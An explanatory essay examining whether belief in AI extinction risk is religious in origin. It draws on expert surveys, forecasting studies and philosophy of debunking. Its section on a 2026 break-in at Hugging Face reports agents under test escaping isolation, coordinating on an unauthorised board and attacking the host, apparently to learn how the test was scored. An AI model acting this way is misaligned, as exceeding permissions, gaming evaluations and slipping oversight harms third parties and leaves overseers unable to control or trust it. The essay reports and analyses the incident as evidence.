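AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, written by the survey's leader, gives reasons to doubt that worried people were so much keener to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid respondents, and about 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Only 10.3 per cent said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Among people who had thought about those impacts little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample.

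That last result is good evidence against the charge that committed worriers produced the median. It is much weaker evidence that the belief is well founded, because these respondents could hardly have examined the arguments. Some of them may have picked up the figure from colleagues or the news, as Ball would expect, and others may have meant only that they couldn't rule the outcome out. AI Impacts doesn't claim that the forecasts are very reliable, but says they refute the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

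The wording of a question also affects the answers. Researchers gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. People with a settled view of the future would not give dates 56 years apart in answer to such similar questions. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart and their co-authors found that 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how they were asked, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

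The survey has a more serious gap as a test of Sankar's claim, which is about people at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think it probably under-represents them, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from. The survey shows that people can believe in AI risk without belonging to that world, but it doesn't show how those who do belong to it came to their belief.

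*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a much smaller survey, polled people who came to a talk about AI risk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, though the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime. A newcomer who took the audience's views as typical of informed people would have been badly misled.

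### Why argument didn't bring forecasters together

If people believe in AI risk because they have heard only one side, they should change their minds when they hear the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a relevant experiment from April and May 2023, when the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants were experts, and the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They read and argued for weeks and tried to identify developments before 2030 that would change their minds.

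At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. They understood one another's arguments reasonably well, and different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. More of it seemed to come from differences in general outlook, such as views about how quickly the world usually changes and how much evidence an unprecedented claim requires.

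The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed less about the long term. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over that period, including a collapse in population or well-being, the median estimate was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent in the concerned group. So the sceptics did not dismiss the idea, but they expected events to move much more slowly.

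The sceptics changed their minds as little as the concerned group did, so a critic can't treat the concerned group's persistence as a sign of faith without saying the same of the sceptics. The experiment suggests that people on both sides start with an outlook that the arguments don't change. It doesn't show whose outlook is more reliable. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and no one has a comparable record on questions about the end of the century.

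Rosenberg and colleagues published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked forecasters to consider different speeds of AI progress. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of the world's population is about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists gave the same reason, that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale. The estimates depend on the speed of progress, which people can measure, and one would not expect this if the forecasters were merely repeating a prophecy.

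None of these studies separates religious causes of the belief from other causes. To do that, researchers would need to measure something like Sankar's "god-shaped hole" before people encountered the arguments about AI, give everyone the same arguments, and see whether the people with the greatest longing were more likely to accept them. They would also need to compare people with different religious upbringings but the same technical training. Until such results exist, the causal premise of the religion critique rests on anecdotes and the resemblance between the religious and AI stories.

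### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Both publicly changed their minds about AI timelines around the time that ChatGPT and its successor models appeared. Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. In a TED talk quoted by International Business Times, Bengio said that he and his colleagues had expected AI to take decades or even centuries, but that it might now be only a few years away.

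Accounts like these are fallible evidence, because people are often wrong about what persuaded them. But the timing supports these accounts. Both men had long careers in AI and changed their minds in the same months, just after AI systems improved sharply. It would be strange for a spiritual need to arise in both of them at that point. Both also had an interest in dismissing the danger. Bengio has said that he paid too little attention to it for years, partly because it is hard for a researcher to accept that his life's work could do harm.

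The progress they observed gave them a reason to think that very capable machines might come soon, but it did not by itself show what those machines would do. For that, they relied on arguments that others had already made. In the *Newsnight* interview in which he called a 10 per cent chance of extinction not unreasonable, Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. He listed ways a machine could wipe out humanity "if it wanted to", such as designing viruses, but the speed of progress doesn't show whether a machine would want to.

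### The belief came before the technology

In the early 2000s, before anyone had built anything like today's AI systems, some people were already confident that AI would lead to catastrophe. Their confidence can't have originally come from the systems that believers now cite as evidence, and the conclusion stayed the same when the arguments for it changed. This history gives critics a better objection than the charge that the belief sounds religious.

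In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined the classic arguments that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made famous. Many of them involved a sudden leap from unimpressive AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI, too fast for anyone to notice and correct a problem. They also relied heavily on the fact that most goals a machine could have would be bad for humanity. Garfinkel replied that progress might well be gradual, and that engineers shape a machine's behaviour and abilities together and can discard what works badly, rather than picking its goals at random from all possible goals. He still thought the risk deserved work, but found that the arguments had received far less scrutiny than their influence warranted.

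Many people who stopped believing in a sudden leap in AI capability continued to believe in the catastrophe for other reasons, such as the difficulty of checking what a trained system has learned. We should expect this of people who decided on the conclusion first. Similarly, in an example from Guy Kahane, a doting mother whose son disappoints her finds something else to admire in him.

Suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent likely, then meets an argument that multiplies the odds by five, which raises her estimate to about 21 per cent. If the argument later fails, she should return to 5 per cent. If she stays at 21 per cent without finding another argument, she was not relying on the first one, even if she said she was.

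The surveys give the critic some further support. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey from 2012 to 2014 found that ordinary technical researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 7 per cent, while people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put it at around 20 per cent. AI Impacts found a median of 5 per cent for extremely bad outcomes in 2016 and again in 2023. Over those seven years, researchers brought forward their date for machines that outdo people at every task from 2061 to 2047, but their typical estimate of the danger did not change. They might have been responding to evidence, if good news about safety happened to balance the shorter time left to prepare. But 5 per cent may also simply be the number people give for a frightening possibility they can't exclude.

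Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, takes the objection further. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." Observations can't really support the forecast if none could count against it.

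It can be reasonable to keep believing a conclusion after the first argument for it fails. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, and suggested forces that were far too weak to move them. Geologists were right to reject those forces, but Wegener was right that the continents had moved, and he still had matching coastlines and fossils as evidence. Believers in AI risk needed comparable support when their old arguments failed. The best candidate is the idea that people may be unable to control something much more capable than they are, which Turing had already expressed without relying on a sudden leap. This idea gives some reason to worry, but it can't justify great confidence in extinction.

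People have also revised their forecasts in both directions. The median in the AI Impacts survey rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. In the other direction, some people who had feared AI for years stopped believing in AI catastrophe after reading the physicist David Deutsch, whose view of knowledge implies that nobody will create a mind just by making present systems larger. During 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its predicted dates later. Changing a date is weaker evidence of open-mindedness than lowering a probability, since prophets whose predictions fail also change their dates.

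These revisions show that some people who believe in AI risk do revise their views. The objection still applies to people who were sure in 2005 and are equally sure today, unless they can say what they expected to see if they were wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs, without a person directing each one.) According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know the break-in was happening, and hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

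METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in. Its August 2026 report found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR said the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says this is partly what people who fear AI had long worried about.

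The incident does support several things the forecasters had said. The agents pursued their task by means that their developers hadn't authorised and wouldn't have approved. Isolation failed, and the people in charge didn't notice in time. Someone who believed that developers reliably control what their systems do should now be less confident of it. The forecasters also described this kind of failure before anyone could observe it, so they can't have invented the description to fit the facts.

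The incident is much weaker evidence of extinction risk. Nothing suggests that the agents were trying to hurt anyone, and breaking into a computer is very different from killing 8.3 billion people, most of whom would try to survive. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a far more capable system might trick a person into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that this work depends on getting the sequence, the temperature and the order of many steps right, and that it would most likely fail. The break-in doesn't settle this disagreement, because it involved no biology and no physical obstacles.

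How much the break-in should change anyone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely such an incident is if the danger is substantial than if it is negligible. If it is twice as likely, someone who gave catastrophe a 10 per cent chance should go up to about 18 per cent, and someone who gave it 1 per cent should go up to about 2. Both would have responded correctly to the same event, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of nine. A sceptic might dispute the figure of two, arguing that careless testing explains the break-in whether or not AI threatens humanity, which would bring the figure close to one.

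The incident may also have made a catastrophe less likely. According to Insider.gr, OpenAI's chief executive told staff that he was open to slowing down, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development and outside evaluators. Some forecasters in the institute's study expected warnings to reduce the risk in this way.

Little evidence yet shows how the events of 2026 have changed expert opinion. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October. More than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century a chance of at least 10 per cent. That is no higher than the 51 per cent in the AI Impacts survey from December 2024, but the poll was small and asked a different question, so the comparison can't show that opinion stayed the same. In the Cybernews poll, 37.9 per cent named human misuse as the main danger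 of the next ten years, more than named runaway machines.

### Three believers

Three invented people show how the same belief can fare differently. Each thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will cause human extinction.

Nadia joined an online forum about AI at university and made most of her friends there. She puts the chance of extinction at 30 per cent because people she admires do. She can repeat their arguments, but when somebody finds a fault in one, she waits to see what others on the forum say and then agrees with them.

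In Kahane's schema, the process that explains Nadia's belief is trust in the forum. The causal premise is true, since she has no other source. The epistemic premise needs more care. Trusting well-informed people is usually a good way to learn, but the forum attracts people who already find the idea plausible, and its members learn from one another. Suppose Nadia would otherwise give extinction a 2 per cent chance, and each friend's opinion, if independent, would multiply the odds by 1.5. Ten independent friends would raise her estimate to about 54 per cent. If all ten got the view from the same person, they should count as one and raise it only to about 3 per cent.

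Nadia's estimate of 30 per cent is therefore unjustified once she learns how the forum works. She should return to what she would think without the forum, and may then consider other evidence, such as the surveys. This debunking argument succeeds without relying on religion, and it would work equally well against someone who joined a forum of optimists and concluded that AI was harmless.

Tom grew up in a church that expected the end of the world, and lost his faith at seventeen. He admits that the idea of human extinction from AI gripped him at once because the story felt familiar. He then spent two years reading Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their critics. He put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, then lowered it to 10 after Garfinkel's objections persuaded him that a sudden leap in AI capabilities was unlikely.

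Sankar's explanation fits Tom's first interest perfectly, and that interest clearly looks religious in origin. But the explanation doesn't meet Kahane's conditions, because Tom came to hold the belief for reasons, and he lowered his estimate when one of them failed. A critic who thinks Tom is wrong has to find a mistake in his remaining reasons. At most, knowing about the church helps the critic decide where to look. Tom's arguments probably don't establish that the figure should be 10 per cent rather than 3. If he chooses a number by feel, his childhood may have pushed it up, which would give him some reason to be less sure of the figure, but not to abandon the belief.

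Ruth manages computer networks for a hospital and had no opinion about AI until the summer of 2026. She read the reports on Hugging Face and understood them better than most people would. Within a week she believed there was a 15 per cent chance of extinction.

A person may come to believe that developers can lose control of their AI agents by reading reports that it has happened. This process tracks the truth, because the reports would have been different if the agents had stayed within their limits. No community selected her, and nobody taught her a doctrine. She should allow for the many tests that weren't reported, but one failure on this scale is enough to show that such failures happen.

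If she can only cite the plot of a film when asked how a break-in leads to everyone's death, her belief about extinction is poorly supported. Like Jack with his cloud chamber, she has good information about the first event but no reason to think it leads to the second. The film would have led her to believe in that step whether or not the danger was real, so the schema debunks her 15 per cent estimate but not her belief about control. She could repair the belief about extinction by finding an argument for the missing step and checking it, though she might find, as Tom did, that it supports a lower number.

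## When is dismissing AI warnings as religious a fallacy?

Nadia, Tom and Ruth already believe in AI catastrophe. Most people who hear a warning about it don't, and they have to decide how much weight to give someone else's belief. The religion critique is meant as a reason to give it none. If the person warning them gives an argument, they can check it themselves, and her religion doesn't affect whether the steps follow. But if they have only her word, they have to rely on her, so anything that makes her unreliable matters.

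### Which parts of the case rest on someone's word

Most warnings about AI mix the two. The table separates some parts of the case by what a listener has to rely on.

| Part of the case | What a listener relies on | Whether the speaker's bias matters |
|---|---|---|
| A system with a task has a reason to avoid a shutdown. | An argument that anyone can follow | No. A critic has to find a faulty step. |
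| AI agents broke into Hugging Face. | Reports by people who investigated | Only if it led them to misreport what they found. |
| AI executives express more fear in private than in public. | Jacob Coxon's word | Yes, until other people confirm or deny it. |
| The chance of extinction in the next decade is above 10 per cent. | Evan Hubinger's judgement | Yes. |
| Nobody has a good answer to the main argument. | The judgement of whoever presents it | Yes. |

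Hubinger's figure depends on his judgement because the arguments for AI risk give reasons to worry but no formula for turning those reasons into a probability. A listener can't check the figure by recalculating it, so she has to ask how good his judgement is. The religion critique is therefore a much greater threat to the figure than to the argument about shutdown.

A reader could check every step in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book and find it sound, but she would still be trusting them to have searched for the best objections and reported them fairly. People who want a conclusion to be true, or who have built their lives around it, often do a poor job of looking for objections to it. She can guard against this by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's critics, which will teach her more than studying the two men's psychology would.

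In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes the rule that "argument screens off evidence from authority". MIRI accepts that people should mark down a claim that sounds like a crank's, but only until they have heard the reasons for it. Suppose a man in a filthy coat tells you that the bridge ahead has collapsed. You may reasonably doubt him because of how he looks, but once you can see the gap in the road, his appearance is no longer a reason to doubt him.

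The rule works for the bridge because anyone can recognise a gap. It works less well for someone who can't tell a good argument about AI from a bad one, because hearing the argument gives her little evidence beyond what she already knew about the speaker.

### When you can discount a witness

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines cases where people respond to disagreement by calling the other person biased. He defines bias as a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions on a subject. A biased person may still be right on a particular occasion, but her opinion is weaker evidence.

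You might conclude that an opponent is biased by reasoning that you are right, so she must be wrong, and that since she is clever and well informed, only bias could explain her mistake. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would let anybody dismiss any opponent, even one who knew far more about the subject. This reasoning is a more elaborate version of Ezekiel Bulver's.

He finds a better way in an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a high-school music contest, you are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, but then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that Kirsten really did play better, because you know that parents tend to favour their own children. But if he is also a professional contest judge, with training that helps him avoid favouritism, knowing that he is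 the father is no longer enough to discount his opinion.

From cases like this, Ballantyne derives conditions for discounting what someone tells you. You need reason to accept each of the following.

- Some factor tends to bias judgements on this question.
- The factor is present in this person's case.
- You know of nothing that counteracts it.
- You have searched properly for something that might.

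He adds the last condition because someone who never looks for a counteracting factor will easily meet the one before it. He also warns that the factor you use to discount someone else's judgement must not apply to your own, or you will have discounted yours as well.

Shyam Sankar's explanation does not clearly meet the first condition. In one of Ballantyne's examples, oil companies pay climate researchers, and people can draw on long experience of how money affects judgement. Nobody has comparable experience of how a longing for God affects forecasts about software. Membership of a close community, as in Nadia's case, is more likely to meet the condition, because it is well known that friends repeat one another's opinions.

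The critic then has to show that the factor applies to the person who gave the warning. If most AI researchers shared the outlook of effective altruism, as Sankar says, a listener could assume that a researcher she knew nothing else about shared it too. She couldn't assume this about Geoffrey Hinton, because she can find out how he formed his opinion.

Hinton's case also shows why it matters to look for factors that counteract bias, since his career gave him an interest in dismissing the danger. If a researcher has spent weeks arguing with sceptics, or has lowered her estimate of the danger after losing an argument, that is some reason to think her opinion isn't simply her community's. A critic who hasn't asked about such things isn't yet entitled to call her biased.

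Critics also have to consider what they want to be true. Sankar's company sells AI software, but nearly everyone has a reason to want AI to be safe, because they don't want to die. By Freud's definition, the belief that AI is safe is an illusion whenever the wish to survive is a large part of why someone holds it. If such a wish is enough to discredit a person's view, it also discredits the views of most people who offer reassurance about AI.

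If these conditions are met, a listener can discount Nadia's opinion, but they don't justify discounting every AI researcher at once. If they aren't met, Nadia is an informed person who disagrees with the listener. Roger White's discussion of G. A. Cohen suggests that a sceptical listener then has some reason to raise her own estimate of the risk.

### How much a discount changes

Suppose that Maria, an invented listener, thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A researcher then resigns from an AI company and says publicly that the danger is real. Maria thinks someone in his position would do this 40 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. If *r* is the ratio between these two figures, her new credence should be

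(*r* × 0.05) / (*r* × 0.05 + 0.95).

Here *r* is 4, so her credence rises from 5 per cent to about 17.

Maria now learns that the researcher belongs to a movement whose members expect a catastrophe. She estimates that he would speak out 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 40 per cent of the time if it weren't. The ratio falls to 1.5, and her credence should be about 7 per cent. If she becomes certain that his ideology alone determined what he would say, so that he would speak out 60 per cent of the time in either case, the ratio is 1. His testimony is then no evidence either way, and her credence should return to 5 per cent.

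She should still give the danger some probability. For that probability to fall even to 1 per cent, he would have to be about five times likelier to give his warning if there were no danger than if there were, which would make him what Kevin Klement calls anti-reliable.

But the critic can greatly weaken the testimony without proving his explanation. Suppose Maria thinks there is an even chance that ideology alone decided what the researcher would say, and that otherwise her original figures were right. Averaging the two possibilities, she should expect the warning 50 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 35 per cent of the time if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.4, and her credence should again be about 7 per cent. On these figures, she loses most of the support the testimony had given her even if she only half believes the critic. This is a good reason for people with evidence about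 AI to publish it rather than ask the public to trust them.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the researcher, such as METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, is just as strong even if Maria gives his word no weight.

### How people judge bias and debunking

Ballantyne doubts that people are good at applying his conditions. He reviews research on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in others much more readily than in oneself. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, and a biased opinion feels just like an unbiased one. The tendency persisted even when psychologists let people read or hear detailed reports of what others had been thinking.

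People also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so when someone who knows the facts disagrees with them, bias seems the obvious explanation. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the president's decision to invade Iraq saw him as more biased by self-interest than students who agreed with it did.

Ballantyne compares a person who checks herself for bias with a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. A lack of oxygen can ruin the pilot's reasoning while it still seems sound to her, so she needs an oxygen detector, not another look at her fuel calculation. Critics who look inward and find no wish for AI to be safe are in the same position, as are believers who find no cult-like thinking in themselves.

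Psychologists have also found that people explain what others do by their character and neglect their circumstances. If a cyclist crashes, onlookers think he is reckless, though he may be a careful rider who was late for an appointment. Ben Goertzel explains Coxon's resignation by his character when he says that Coxon believed in AI doom before he joined a laboratory. That account may well be true, but observers are inclined to accept such explanations too quickly.

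Ballantyne thinks people are right to discount biased witnesses in easy cases, such as Aksel's father or scientists paid by oil companies. In harder disputes, he thinks they should call their opponents biased less often and be less confident in their own opinions.

Listeners also face the difficulty of deciding what an explanation of somebody's belief shows. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo studied this in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, using five online experiments with participants in the United States. In the first, 173 people read about Michael, who learns that a region of his brain was active when he expressed one of his beliefs, for example that there is a God or that germs cause some diseases. They then rated how this should affect his confidence in the belief, from −3 to +3.

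The average answer was +1.36 when Michael learned that activity in the region usually accompanies true beliefs, and −0.40 when he learned that it usually accompanies false ones. So people do respond to information about whether a process is reliable. But a third group read only that the region is active when people express beliefs on that subject, which is no evidence either way, and their average was +0.83.

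Plunkett and colleagues suspected that these participants took the activity as a sign that Michael's brain was working properly. In the second experiment, they told 107 people that the region was working either normally or abnormally, and that activity there has no connection with whether a belief is true. The average was still +0.75 for a normal region, and close to zero for an abnormal one. They found a similar pattern in a third experiment, when the explanation involved genes, styles of reasoning or childhood attachment.

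The fourth experiment separated two senses of "normal", common and healthy. Participants read that believers in God tend to show a certain pattern of brain activity. They thought Michael should become more confident that God exists if the pattern came from a brain system "doing what it evolved to do" (+0.39), and less confident if it came from a defect (−0.45). Whether the pattern was common or rare made no difference. The researchers excluded about half of the participants, mostly for failing questions about what they had read, but the results were similar with everyone included.

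In the last experiment, 539 people judged a discovery about the causes of belief in God or of atheism. Atheists were more sceptical of research that traced atheism to a malfunction than of research that traced it to normal brain activity. For research on belief in God, the reverse was true. Participants who believed in God showed no clear difference.

These results suggest that many people judge whether a belief is true by whether its cause sounds healthy. This is a poor guide, because an agency detector that works exactly as it evolved to may still give mostly false alarms. A debunker is supposed to establish the epistemic premise, that the process behind the belief does not track the truth on this subject, but these listeners will assume it without argument if the explanation sounds like a diagnosis.

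Nobody has run these experiments on belief in AI risk. If the pattern holds for this belief too, Sankar's remark that an ideology "has taken over the minds of our researchers" would make it less credible just by suggesting that something has gone wrong with the researchers. His "god-shaped hole" might have a weaker effect, since he says every human being has one, and a religious listener could see it as a healthy part of human nature.

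### Cegłowski's outside argument

Some critics go further and advise people to disregard the arguments for AI risk, however good they seem. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine a visit from people in strange robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. In this scenario, the listener questions them for an hour and is completely persuaded.

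Cegłowski calls judging their claim on its merits the inside view. On the outside view, you ignore what they say and notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, which suggests a cult. He thinks you should trust the outside view both here and for AI risk. He says that believers in AI risk expect a being with all the attributes of God, insist that everyone must act now, and need money. He calls their belief "a form of religion" and suggests that very clever people may be especially vulnerable to conversion.

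The talk as a whole doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because Cegłowski first makes eleven objections to the arguments themselves. One is that intelligence doesn't guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier. MIRI replies that people are much easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats. Cegłowski offers the outside view to people who find the arguments persuasive anyway.

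His example works because the details about the visitors are evidence of how they came to believe in the UFO. People who live in a remote compound rarely meet anyone who disagrees with them, and people who speak in unison provide only as much evidence as one witness. But urgency and requests for money are about as common in true warnings as in false ones, so they do little to help a listener judge whether a warning is true. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam will also say that everyone must act now, and she will also need money.

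Several of his outside objections are about the effects of believing in superintelligence. He says the belief makes rich men think they are Batman and encourages companies to collect as much data as they can. If he is right, people have reason to dislike the movement and to keep its members away from power, but none of this affects the probability of a catastrophe.

A listener who takes the outside view, judging a belief by who holds it, also has to consider who holds it now. MIRI answered Cegłowski in 2017 that AI risk looked respectable even on the surface, and listed prominent researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The AI Impacts surveys have since found that belief in AI risk is common among the AI researchers who answer them.

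Cegłowski also compared AI risk to string theory, calling it "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, which recommends the talk, quotes the remark without its last four words. Those words matter because the technology has changed. Researchers can now give AI systems tasks and observe whether they resist being shut down, though they can't test systems that don't exist yet.

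Cegłowski's talk begins with a story that counts against its own advice to take the outside view. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. On the outside view, this concern should have looked very suspect, because the people discussing the end of the world were very clever men working together in a remote compound. But Cegłowski calls the concern legitimate. He says that physicists at Los Alamos analyzed the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety, and that they could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. They settled the question by taking the inside view. We have no comparable laws for predicting what a very capable AI system will do, which is a reason to be less certain either that it will cause a catastrophe or that it won't.

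### The record of failed prophecies

A more careful critic can argue from the track record of similar prophecies rather than from how believers dress or live. Over the centuries, many people have announced that a godlike being would soon arrive, that those who prepared would enjoy a paradise, and that everyone would otherwise perish. Every such prophecy that named a date now past has been false. Warnings about superintelligence can sound much the same, so the critic starts with a low probability and demands strong evidence before raising it.

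Doubting AI warnings because earlier prophecies of doom failed is an argument by induction, not a fallacy, and it allows that the next prophecy could be true. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace says that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of a success next time is 1 in *n* + 2. After 100 failed prophecies, that is about 1 per cent. Evidence ten times more likely to exist if the danger were real than if it weren't, which is only ordinary strength, would raise the probability to about 9 per cent.

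The track record of such predictions also depends on which ones the critic counts. A physicist who warned in 1942 that a single bomb might soon destroy a city was predicting sudden, terrible change, as was a doctor who warned in January 2020 that a new virus might kill millions. The record is mixed if the critic counts every claim of that kind. To find only failures, he has to count only claims about godlike beings, and then explain why a forecast about machines belongs with those rather than with forecasts about bombs and viruses.

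The failure of religious prophecies would be stronger evidence against AI forecasters if, as a critic could claim, they used the same methods as the prophets. In Justin McBrayer's example of a charlatan who predicts the end of the world every year, the record is damning because he is still using the same method. But people who expected the Second Coming relied on scripture and revelation. Their failed predictions are only weak evidence against someone who reasons from how AI systems behave, though she may also be wrong.

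Anyone who checks past forecasts of human extinction will find that they all failed, however great the danger was, because nobody would be alive to check if one had come true. This doesn't make the forecasters more credible, but it does make our survival so far weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Some critics contrast AI warnings with climate warnings, which rest on models with a long record of projecting warming that then took place. AI researchers have repeatedly promised machines that they failed to deliver, and funders have more than once lost patience with them. These critics suspect that the exaggeration comes from a religious habit of expecting a transformed world.

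AI researchers' poor forecasting record is a fair reason to discount their predictions, whether or not their ideas have religious origins. But most of the failed promises were about how soon AI would become useful, so they give much more reason to doubt short timelines than to doubt that very capable machines would be dangerous. Researchers may also now be underestimating the pace of progress. Those in the AI Impacts surveys have moved their predicted dates earlier, which would be surprising if progress kept falling short of their expectations.

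MIRI replies to arguments from past failures with the example of the Wright brothers. Many people have believed they could fly, and nearly all were deluded, but anyone who bet against the Wrights for that reason would have lost. MIRI concludes that winning such bets requires studying the physics and engineering.

That is good advice for people who can follow the engineering. But the gambler would have won almost every earlier bet by assuming that each new inventor was deluded too. If he couldn't understand the designs, he might have done worse by trying to judge them than by betting against everyone.

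### Ignoring arguments you can't assess

Cegłowski says he is easy to persuade. In his twenties he listened to a radio programme about conspiracies while driving home at night through the Vermont forests, and he sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He was later delighted to find an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that presented distrusting one's own reactions as a virtue.

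In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. This stopped when he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another, since Noah's flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

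He calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness and defends it with the same arithmetic that applies to Maria. If false arguments on some subject convince you as often as true ones do, being convinced is no evidence, and you should keep the probability you started with. He thinks taking strange ideas seriously is a mistake for 99 per cent of people, 99 per cent of the time. People with little education know that a clever talker could argue them into anything, so they refuse to believe whatever sounds weird.

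A layperson who treats the arguments for AI risk in this way commits no fallacy. She is claiming that she can't tell whether the arguments are good, which may well be true, rather than that they are bad because of who makes them. She can make this claim without calling anybody religious.

However, this policy gives critics only limited support. Alexander jokes that when someone offers him a new theory of the Bronze Age, he will refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility that you might be right". His arithmetic supports keeping his existing view, but not ruling out the new theory. If Maria ignores every argument she hears about AI, she will still think there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone will die, which is a serious risk.

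Alexander can also defer to historians, who broadly agree with one another and don't give Velikovsky a one-in-ten chance of being right. AI researchers' estimates of the danger vary widely around a median of 10 per cent. A layperson can reasonably decline to choose between these experts, but deferring to them won't lead her to think the danger is negligible.

Her reactions may also be some evidence of whether an argument is true. If a true argument would convince her 90 per cent of the time and a false one 60 per cent, being convinced should multiply her odds by 1.5, raising her probability from 5 per cent to about 7. Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases, but not on subjects he knows little about and in which arguments are notorious for misleading people.

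The policy does the most harm when a strange warning is true. Suppose Maria will hear 100 such warnings in her life, and one of them is true but she can't tell which. If she ignores them all, she will be right 99 times. Suppose also that she would lose 1 unit by taking a precaution against any one warning, and 1,000 by taking none against the real danger. She would then lose 1,000 by ignoring every warning and only 100 by heeding every one, assuming the precautions work. If she would lose 50 by taking each precaution, heeding every warning would lose her 5,000, and she would do better to ignore them. So her inability to judge the arguments doesn't settle what she should do, because that also depends on how much she would lose by taking the precautions.

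Cegłowski objects to multiplying "enormous numbers" by "tiny probabilities", because doing so can make almost any demand look reasonable. His objection is fair when the probability is one in a billion and more or less invented, but it is much weaker when the probability is 5 or 10 per cent.

Alexander is glad that some people never develop this helplessness. He writes that they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Other people can then start to consider the idea. People who ignore strange arguments therefore rely on others to examine them.

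He admires the way medicine handles this. A good doctor ignores an exciting new study until other researchers have repeated it and specialist bodies have reviewed it, because so many studies turn out to be wrong. AI has the beginnings of such a system in independent evaluators like METR, although they can't test machines that don't exist yet.

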